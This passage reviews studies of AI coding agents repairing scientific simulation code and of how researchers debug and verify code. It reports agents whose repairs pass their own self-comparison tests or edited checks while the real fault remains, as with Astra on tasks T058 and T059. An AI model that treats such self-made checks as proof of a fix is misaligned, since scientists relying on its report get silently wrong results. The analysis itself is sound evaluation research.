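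### Different results from the same agent

Fourteen of the models attempted every task at least three times. In 28.0% of the model-task pairs, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. Gemini's results were mixed on 33 of the 85 tasks, Kimi's on 29 and Astra's on 8. A single run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can or cannot fix a particular bug, especially for the less consistent models.

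As in the clinical analysis, comparing the outputs of several runs would miss failures that occur in every run. Astra's scores imply that it failed more than 20 tasks on all three attempts. If the outputs differ, the user still has to decide which one is right.

Combining models raises the same problem. With one attempt per model at each task, Fable solved 57 tasks, and the fifteen models together solved 72. Eleven of those 72 were solved by only one model, and no model solved the other 13 tasks. To benefit from combining models, a user would have to pick a correct repair from as many as fifteen, and that is possible here only with the private checks.

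Success also varied by codebase. Astra and Sol each had a success rate of about 47% on the PLUTO tasks, but on the nine Athena++ tasks Astra's rate was 96.3% and Sol's was 38.5%.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

To find out why agents failed, Geng and colleagues reviewed 358 attempts by Fable and Astra, 125 of which were failures. A reviewer, working with a language model, read the agents' actions, program output and grading results, then compared failures with successes on the same task. No domain expert confirmed the resulting labels, and nobody repeated the review independently. The cause of 17 failures remained unclear.

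| Main cause of failure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the code's own conventions | 71.4% | 64.9% |
| Edit in the wrong place | 10.7% | 17.0% |

(The percentages give every task equal weight. Fable's correspond to 20 and 3 of its 28 failures.)

Task T013 is an example of a convention mismatch. LAPS simulates plasma in small time steps and periodically updates the step size, with a rule for when to keep the previous size. Both models wrote timestep code that ran but left out this rule, and Astra did so in all three of its attempts. The output matched the reference on a coarse grid but departed from it on a finer grid at one of the periodic updates, presumably because the agents' code changed the step size where LAPS would have kept it.

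Such a run does not crash, and its output looks like ordinary plasma. Slightly different results at two reasonable step sizes do not look like an error either, because a simulation only approximates the equations. An agent that tested only the coarse case would have seen the right numbers, but could not have confirmed that they were right.

A much smaller error caused the failures in T035, a task about tracers (substances carried by the simulated ocean water) in MITgcm. All four attempts reconstructed nearly the same table of coefficients, with one coefficient truncated. The tracer that depended on that coefficient diverged from the reference, while another tracer matched.

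It is debatable whether these count as scientific errors. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate alternative may differ from the reference. In their review of SciCode, Hu and colleagues treated unstated conventions as defects in the benchmark because these conventions caused the tests to reject correct solutions. That view seems right for a new solver, where any sound timestep rule will do. A group that maintains an existing code has a stronger reason to insist on the old rule, because if a repair changes the results even slightly, the group can no longer compare new simulations directly with old ones.

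Even then, an agent can follow only the conventions it can discover. Some are visible in neighboring routines or comments. Others may exist only in the lines Geng and colleagues removed, and the agent would have to know them from training or guess. A person maintaining LAPS could ask the developers, or check an earlier version or old output files, which the benchmark has to withhold because they would contain the answer. The 71.4% and 64.9% figures do not separate conventions that a careful reader could have found from those that nobody could have worked out.

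### Tests that a wrong repair also passes

Edits in the wrong place were less common, but one recurred surprisingly often. Three PLUTO tasks concern gas cooling. The planted defects affected a minimum temperature (T055) and two constants, the rotational temperature (T057) and the vibrational temperature (T058). In nine failed attempts on these tasks, the agents left the defect alone and changed a natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm in another routine. The natural logarithm of a number is about 2.3 times its base-10 logarithm, so this was a large change to a line that was presumably correct. Astra made this change in all three of its attempts on T057. The review does not establish why the agents changed this line.

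On T058, one of Astra's attempts succeeded by restoring the constant in a different file. For both the failed and the successful repair, the agent ran its revised program more than once and found that the outputs matched each other. Only the private check, which compared the outputs with the original code's results, distinguished the two repairs.

Comparing a program with itself is a legitimate test of repeatability. It can reveal a stray random number, for example, or parallel processes that finish in a different order each time. But a program that computes the wrong temperature will compute the same wrong temperature on the next run. The probabilities make this clear. After a test has passed, the odds that the repair is correct are

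$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

A correct repair and a wrong one are almost equally likely to pass a self-comparison, so passing barely changes the odds that the agent fixed the bug. The repair loop ends anyway, because a pass doesn't trigger another round.

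Task T059 had a related problem, with a planted defect in how PLUTO hands off a calculation from one substep to the next. In its failed attempts, Astra modified a routine that limits the error and then tested its own edit, so the test could pass while the handoff stayed broken.

To get an error signal, the agent needs a standard from outside its own program, such as the prepared checks that Ning and colleagues gave their agents. In T058, a published vibrational temperature might have been enough, because it is a physical constant for each kind of molecule.

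Some attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the repair. In an Athena++ chemistry task (T002), Fable, and Astra in two attempts, made the correct edit but left out four groups of required output from control runs. Four other attempts by Astra included all the required output and passed. A harness could catch such omissions by checking the output against a list of required files.

### Training a model on the checks

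An agent has no access to the private checks while it works, but a developer can use them for training. Geng and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. The reward for each repair was its partial credit. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks from LAPS and MITgcm's ocean biogeochemistry module. After 30 training steps, they tested it on repair tasks outside its training set.

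| Code | Test tasks | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPS | 14 | 0.357 | 0.857 |
| MITgcm biogeochemistry | 21 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

If every repair had received either full credit or none, these averages would mean that the model went from 5 to 12 repairs on LAPS and from 6 to 12 on MITgcm.

The training method compares eight attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earned the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

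$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

and training encourages attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. This causes trouble when an attempt reaches the limit on its length. It gets no reward, so training discourages it, even if the agent was on its way to a correct repair. Long attempts are often the ones at the hardest bugs.

In one run, the model cut its writing per turn from about 1,125 tokens to 327. It then ran out of turns more often, so more attempts received zero reward. The average reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573, then fell to 0.078. Geng and colleagues solved this by counting unfinished attempts in the group average but not training on them directly. With that change, the reward rose throughout training, and fewer attempts hit a limit.

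The gains on new tasks are large, but the test was much easier than ScienceIDE-Hard. The instructions gave the model the file, the line and the type of edit, so it did not have to find the bug, which is the step where the larger models went wrong on T058. The test tasks also came from the two codes the model had trained on. Some of the gain may come from learning how those codes do things, which would be useful to the groups that maintain them but may not carry over to other software. Geng and colleagues did not repeat the training with other random seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown.

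### Real bugs from 98 projects

Most of the defects in ScienceIDE are artificial. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, drew instead on the bug reports, code changes and literature of real projects. Their benchmark has 119 tasks from 98 GitHub repositories in 20 fields, led by chemistry (24 tasks), materials science (16) and biology (13). The projects average about 80,600 lines of code, and the reference repair adds 118 lines on average and deletes 45. The tasks are of three types:

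- Issue-driven tasks (52) start from a confirmed bug. The agent receives a short description of the symptom, for example that two ways of calculating a quantity give inconsistent results.
- Expert-exploratory tasks (49) start from a scientific workflow that runs but behaves oddly, such as one with biased results. The agent has to work out the cause.
- Engineering-integration tasks (18) involve a capability that is missing or incomplete across several modules. The agent has to connect the whole chain, from reading the input to the numerical solver.

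The agent can run a set of public tests while it works. After it submits its repair, the harness runs private tests that vary, for example, the problem size, boundary conditions and input order. A task counts as solved if every private test passes. Xu and colleagues call the share of solved tasks pass@1, where the 1 stands for one attempt, which may include many rounds of repair.

| Model and harness | Public tests passed | Private tests passed | Tasks solved | Issue-driven | Expert-exploratory | Engineering-integration |
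|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 99.2% | 78.8% | 46.2% | 36.5% | 59.2% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 100% | 73.2% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Codex | 94.1% | 63.6% | 31.9% | 17.3% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| Nex N2, Codex | 93.3% | 61.9% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 36.7% | 27.8% |
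| DeepSeek-V4-flash, Claude Code | 98.3% | 61.4% | 23.5% | 19.2% | 26.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Codex | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% | 5.8% | 24.5% | 11.1% |

The problem is clearest with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its repairs passed every public test on all 119 tasks, but 69 of the repairs were still wrong.

Opus 5 had a public score of 96.6%, while its repairs passed 75.1% of the private tests. Xu and colleagues instead compare the public score with the 47.9% of tasks that Opus 5 solved. This exaggerates the gap, because the public score is an average over tests, whereas a task counts as solved only if every private test passes. The agents did little damage to working code, since between 95% and 98% of the private tests that passed before the repair still passed afterward.

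Every model solved a larger share of the exploratory tasks than of the issue-driven ones, although the exploratory tasks are supposed to require more independent reasoning. This may be because the exploratory tasks come with a runnable workflow and background on the science, while the issue-driven tasks describe known bugs without any hint about the fix. The two groups also come from different projects, so the difference may instead reflect which bugs ended up in each group.

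### Four ways to fail, in one example

Xu and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four mechanisms. A trap in Task 031, from the brain-recording software MNE-Python, can illustrate all four. Recordings of electrical activity often use an average reference, meaning the program subtracts the mean of all the sensors from each one. If a recording combines different types of sensor, the program has to average each type separately.

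Suppose three sensors of one type read 10, 20 and 30, and three of another type read 100, 200 and 300. Subtracting each type's own mean, 20 or 200, turns the first group into −10, 0 and 10. Subtracting the mean of all six readings, 110, would turn it into −100, −90 and −80. Both subtractions are valid Python, so neither raises an error.

An agent could get this wrong in any of the four ways:

- Missing scientific knowledge: the agent treats all the sensors as one group, because it does not realize that the mean has meaning only within a type.
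- A surface-level repair: the agent adjusts the output until the visible symptom disappears, without tracing where the wrong reference came from.
- Incomplete coverage: MNE-Python can also apply the reference through a projection, which is a separate path through the code. The agent corrects the direct path and misses this one.
- Failure to generalize: the agent handles the two types of sensor in the visible test but not a third.

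These are hypothetical failures on a real task. The actual counts for each model are below.

| Model | Missing knowledge | Surface-level repair | Incomplete coverage | Failure to generalize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 10 | 22 | 14 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 | 81 |
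| Nex N2 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 | 102 |

(Opus 5 also had four attempts that never completed the run or the evaluation.)

Across the eight models, incomplete coverage was the most common failure mechanism, accounting for 212 of the 632 failures. Missing knowledge accounted for 177, failure to generalize for 148 and surface-level repair for 95. Opus 5 almost never made a surface-level repair, and its most common problem was missing knowledge.

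Each failure received one label, but the boundaries between labels are not sharp. If an agent fixes only one of two code paths, one reviewer could label the failure incomplete coverage and another could label it failure to generalize. This may partly explain why one DeepSeek model had 48 failures of the first kind and 6 of the second, while the other had 19 and 23. The breakdown by category is therefore less reliable than the totals, which come directly from the private tests.

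Both papers acknowledge that their tasks cover scientific software unevenly, and Geng and colleagues add that models may have learned the public source code of these projects in training.

### Does scientific background help?

If agents fail because they lack scientific knowledge, giving them more of it should help. Xu and colleagues ran two models with and without the scientific background on the 91 tasks where they could separate it from the rest of the material. This background included equations, expected properties, excerpts from papers and expert advice on the repair.

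| Model | Solved without background | Solved with background | Only without | Only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 91 | 29 of 91 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 15 of 91 | 21 of 91 | 3 | 9 |

The weaker model solved more tasks with the background and the stronger model solved fewer. Both differences could be due to chance (an exact sign test on the last two columns gives p = 0.15 for DeepSeek and p = 0.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol). On ScienceIDE-Hard, many agents succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on the next, which is a further reason for caution. Repeating each condition several times would have shown how many of these changes were due to the background.

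Xu and colleagues looked at individual cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the background can help or hinder repair. It can supply a constraint that the code does not show, such as a limiting case the result must satisfy. It can also lead the agent to settle on the supplied explanation too early or change more code than the bug required. GPT-5.4 had a similar problem in Song and colleagues' experiment with MOOSE, where a report based on a misread specification led it to change correct code.

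## How researchers debug, and how agents compare

Code written by people also fails often, especially when someone other than its author runs it. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such code fails, using 2,109 replication packages from the Harvard Dataverse, a public repository that social scientists use heavily. These packages, which hold the code and data that researchers publish alongside their papers, contained 9,078 R scripts.

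### Running other people's R scripts

The scripts ran in a clean environment under three versions of R, with a limit of one hour per script and five hours per package. A script counted as a success if it ran to the end under any version. Trisovic and colleagues then repeated the test after automatically removing file paths that existed only on the author's computer, standardizing the text encoding, and adding commands to install missing libraries.

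| | Original scripts | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ran to the end | 952 | 1,472 |
| Stopped on an error | 2,878 | 2,223 |
| Ran out of time | 3,829 | 3,719 |
| Success rate, leaving out timeouts | 25% | 40% |

The well-known figure that 74% of scripts failed therefore excludes the half that were still running when time ran out. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate after cleaning as 56%, but these counts put it at 60%. Combining the two runs gives a success rate of 56%, though it adds only 109 successes. Most of the increase comes from about 2,000 additional scripts that count as timeouts and are excluded from the calculation.

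Cleaning the scripts fixed every error caused by `setwd`, the R command that sets the working folder, and many errors caused by missing libraries. Most of the repaired scripts then stopped on a different and more complex error. Some libraries failed to install or were the wrong version, some files were missing, and some variables did not exist. Trisovic and colleagues trace the nonexistent variables mostly to missing files or incomplete code. Shah and colleagues planted similar faults in their R scripts, and agents with access to the files repaired most cases.

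Trisovic and colleagues also checked the output of three packages in which every script had run. In one, some decimals differed from the original output, possibly because a library was not available for that version of R.

These scripts ran with no one to repair them, so the failure rate measures the code, not the skill of the people who use it. A person with the same script would read the error, correct the path and run it again.

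### How people read an error message

A programmer who gets an error message usually reads it, goes to the line it points to, and forms a hypothesis about the cause. They may then test it by inspecting values, searching the documentation or asking a colleague. *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?* (Barik, Smith et al., 2017) used eye tracking to study the early part of this process. Other researchers had found that better messages did not help students, and suspected that the students weren't reading them.

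Barik and colleagues asked 56 software engineering students to each fix ten compiler errors in a Java library, with up to five minutes per error and no access to the web. The researchers planted the errors themselves, choosing types that take up a lot of programmers' time at Google.

The students did read the messages. Depending on the type of error, 13% to 25% of their eye fixations landed on messages, a lot for such short texts. Reading a message was about as hard as reading source code. Students who struggled more to read the messages were less likely to fix the error, although this difficulty explained only about 16% of the variation.

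In one task, a person can follow the error message to the wrong repair. The Java annotation `@Override` tells the compiler that a method replaces one inherited from a parent class. Barik and colleagues misspelled the method `subList` as `sublist`, so it no longer replaced anything, and the compiler reported that it "must override or implement a supertype method". The editor offered several automatic fixes, including one that removes the annotation.

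Barik and colleagues describe a typical attempt. The programmer reads the message and the suggested fixes, then checks the parent class for a method called `sublist`. Finding none, the programmer concludes that the annotation is a mistake and removes it. Of 55 participants, 53 followed a similar strategy. The error disappears, but the method is still misspelled, and any code that calls `subList` will silently use the inherited version. To find the real cause, the programmer had to look one class further up, where the correctly spelled method was.

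An agent fails in the same way when its repair removes the error message but leaves the fault. The students had fewer resources than most agents, though, because they could not search the web.

Another eye-tracking study, *Visual Attention Patterns in Processing Compiler Error Messages*, found that stronger and weaker students paid similar attention to the messages, but the stronger ones looked more at the faulty lines of code. Attention to the message may therefore not be what separates good debuggers from poor ones.

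Both studies used students and compiler errors. Evidence on scientists comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), which analyzes 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent research task where they had used an AI tool. Debugging was the main purpose in 88 accounts.

Researchers most often pasted an error message into a chat and asked for an explanation or a fix. The errors frequently involved an unfamiliar language or a new software version. One respondent had a script that worked in MATLAB 2022 and failed in MATLAB 2025. Another respondent always tried Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, before asking ChatGPT.

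A few researchers used the tools on faults that produced no error message. One had noticed a wrong result while reviewing a paper and had about 2,000 lines of the authors' code. ChatGPT located the error as soon as the reviewer described it. The reviewer had already noticed that something was wrong, which was the hardest part for agents in the earlier experiments.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

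Checking a published study by hand takes a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project in which 347 researchers were involved in reproducing 110 social science papers. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could help. They first published the experiment in January 2025.

They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events during 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, search its code for errors, and propose further checks of its conclusions. The teams worked under different rules:

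- Human-only teams could not use any AI tool.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT. They could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves, but they could change file paths and set up their own computers.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
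| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The reproduction task needed little debugging. Three of the organizers had already reproduced every result with small changes, such as correcting file paths, so the high rates for the teams that could read the code are unsurprising.

AI-led teams also had a handicap unrelated to debugging skill. The original code was in R or Stata, but ChatGPT could run only Python, and the teams had to try that first. If it failed, they could run ChatGPT's code on their own computers and report back to it, doing by hand what a harness does for an agent. In later focus groups, AI-led participants described made-up lines of reasoning, conversations too long for the model's context and "prolonged debugging loops". They already knew the main results, which may have affected what they remembered.

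The search for coding errors is a better test of how people handle silent failures. The published code ran, but some of it merged datasets or defined variables incorrectly, or did not do what the paper described. An error was major if it could affect the paper's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams (p = 0.006), although both groups included people who could read the code.

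Working with ChatGPT may have drawn attention away from the paper and the code, but the experiment can't confirm that. The advantage was also uneven, with human-only teams that used Stata finding more major errors than any other group. Among AI-assisted teams, heavier users of ChatGPT tended to find more errors, though the differences were not statistically significant.

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI could do, and much better agents have appeared since, such as the version of Claude Code that Alizadeh and colleagues tested. But Alizadeh and colleagues used different papers and tested whether agents could produce results, not whether they could find errors in the code, so their benchmark doesn't show whether the gap in finding major errors has closed.

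### One researcher, with or without Codex

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with a much newer agent. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, they asked five people to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on ten papers, five alone and five with Codex running GPT-5.4, for a total of 50 sessions. The people working alone could search the web but not use AI. Each session was limited to three hours.

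Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long on average as sessions with it. The real difference is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the limit and none with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with Codex, the agent did everything after the person started it. In the other six, the person answered questions, redirected the agent or clarified the task.

Nadgir and colleagues also counted blockers, problems that interrupted the work, such as missing software or broken files. The agent fully or partly solved 112 of its 114 blockers, while the people left 11 of their 60 unsolved. When both met the same type of blocker on the same paper, the agent recovered better 11 times, the person 6 times, and they tied 22 times.

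This comparison favors the agent because it covers only the sessions the agent finished alone. Across all sessions with Codex, participants reported 30 serious blockers, 10 of which needed a person to step in. The agent also caused some of its own blockers, for example by mistaking slow software installations for crashes.

The experiment measured speed but not correctness, because nobody had a verified answer to compare with. The five participants also wrote the study and had experience with this kind of work. A researcher who rarely runs other people's code might gain more from the agent, but might also be less likely to notice a wrong result.

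Neither experiment had people and agents repair the same traceback, so they don't show whether people or agents would fix it more often or faster. The count of shared blockers compares types of problem, not identical errors. The agents' success rates in earlier sections don't show this either, because those experiments didn't have people repair the same scripts.

### What an agent's errors reveal

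Nadgir and colleagues also studied agents working alone on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The corrected version has 39 tasks, and several agents solved more than 97% of them. Most of the debugging in the logs is therefore successful, which makes it useful for comparison with people.

Agents that found the cause of a problem and made a targeted fix succeeded in 95% of 269 cases. Agents that gave up on the original code and wrote their own version succeeded in 68% of 59 cases. The gap was just as wide on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches. Part of the gap may arise because an agent is more likely to start over after a fix has failed.

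One targeted fix required knowledge that few scientists have. A program that trains an image classifier crashed while loading data with 16 parallel processes. The processes communicated through a special file whose full path could not exceed 108 characters, and the benchmark had nested the work folder so deeply that the path was too long. Several agents worked out the cause and set the number of parallel processes to zero, which slowed data loading but did not change the calculation.

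Nadgir and colleagues ran five versions of Codex repeatedly and asked for a confidence rating after each attempt. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, although on these tasks that number was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

### What a comment adds to the output

A colleague who looks at a failing program can often explain more than the error message shows. *RECODE-H*, by Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026), measures how much such explanations help. In each of its 102 tasks, the agent writes a missing part of the code for a machine learning paper. Tests run the agent's version and the original with the same random seed and compare their outputs. The agent has ten rounds, with at most three actions in each, such as reading or changing a file.

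After each round, the agent receives one of five levels of feedback:

- Level 0: the news that the run failed, with access to its log
- Level 1: a short description of what went wrong as well
- Level 2: an explanation of why it went wrong
- Level 3: instructions in plain language for correcting it
- Level 4: the correct code

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved within ten rounds.

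| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.9% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 19.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8% | 26.5% | 43.1% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 27.5% | 34.3% | 47.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 58.8% |
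| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.0% |

Compared with the log alone, an explanation of the cause (Level 2) nearly doubled GPT-5's success rate and quadrupled DeepSeek's. For four of the seven models, the largest gain came when the feedback included the correct code, though Miao and colleagues emphasize the gain from the first short description. Plain-language instructions added little for several models, and nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

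The log was not enough because only 11% of GPT-5's errors were problems of syntax or execution. In 34% of cases it had misunderstood the paper or the instructions, and in 50% it lacked background knowledge or information about the project. The output of a failed test rarely contains the information needed to fix either problem. GPT-5 classified the errors, and human annotators agreed with it on 98 of 100 cases.

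Specific comments may also be more useful than general background. In SWE-bench Science, equations and advice from experts gave no clear benefit. The comments in *RECODE-H* addressed the fault in the agent's latest program, so the agent did not have to work out which background was relevant.

In *RECODE-H*, a language model, o4-mini, writes the "human" feedback after reading the original code, the test results and explanatory notes. Using a model makes the experiment repeatable, but o4-mini has already seen the correct answer. A supervisor reviewing a student's new simulation has experience and a sense of what is plausible, but no correct version to compare it with. The results for Levels 3 and 4 are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a knowledgeable colleague could contribute, and a real colleague would also spend time on every comment.

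Even with the correct code in the feedback, GPT-5 failed on 29 of the 102 tasks. Current models would probably do better, and the limit of three actions per round may have been too low for GPT-5 to fit the code into the project.

### How researchers check code from AI tools

If the message and the log rarely reveal a wrong result, much depends on what researchers check themselves. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the survey accounts by how the respondent had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. After leaving out 21 accounts that were too vague, they had 506. Respondents could mention more than one check:

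| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% |
| Used own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Only one account in thirteen described anything like a reference result. The low figure for tests fits what Trisovic and colleagues found in published R code, where none of the common testing libraries appeared in more than 2,000 packages.

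These shares depend on what respondents chose to write down. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite. In the same survey, 28.7% said they regularly wrote unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. Some of these respondents may have used tests without mentioning it, or may not have thought a short script worth testing.

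Researchers relied on a clean run most when they were debugging:

| Task | Accounts | Running the code was the only check |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 31 (35%) |
| Data handling | 121 | 26 (21%) |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 7 (12%) |

A debugging task starts with an error message, so the obvious sign of success is that the message has gone. PyFixer also stops at that point. Researchers who were solving equations or writing simulations were more careful than those who were debugging, and 34 of the 59 described at least two kinds of check. Some calculated a few values by hand, and others compared the output with a textbook example.

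One respondent admitted to reading the code less as it grew more complicated, and running it to see what happened instead. Silent failures are hardest to find in long programs, so researchers may stop reading carefully when they most need to.

Respondents rated their ability to evaluate the AI's output on a scale from 1 to 5, but the ratings had no reliable relation to the checks they described. The ratings correlated more closely with respondents' confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task (0.30). Programmers with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while more experienced programmers tended to trust themselves more, but the two groups' checks were much the same.

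The survey is a year older than the newest studies of agents. Almost all respondents worked in the United States, and 62% named ChatGPT as their main tool, while only seven named Claude Code. In most accounts, a person probably ran the code and copied the errors back into the chat. With an agent, the harness runs the code and returns the errors to the model, and the researcher may see only the final program and a summary.

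OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026) describes scientists who had handed over more of the work. It presents a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight projects, mostly in biology, in which coding agents updated, sped up or rewrote research software. OpenAI says this is needed because many research tools come from small academic teams that wrote them for a single paper and had little time to test or maintain them.

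*From Implementation to Verification* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one project made quality checks on RNA sequencing data 60 times faster, and another cut the time to generate synthetic genomes from 1,610 seconds to 27. In a third, agents rewrote a 20,000-line program that matches DNA fragments to a genome, and the new version agreed with the old one 99.8% of the time.

OpenAI sells Codex, one of the agents in the report. We also can't tell from eight selected projects how often such work fails. The speedups are still useful evidence of what a skilled team can achieve with agents. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that much of the researchers' work moved from writing code to verifying results.

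A rewrite of an existing program is relatively easy to verify because the old version can supply a reference result for any input. But a researcher still has to look at the remaining 0.2% of the DNA matches and decide whether the new program or the old one is wrong.
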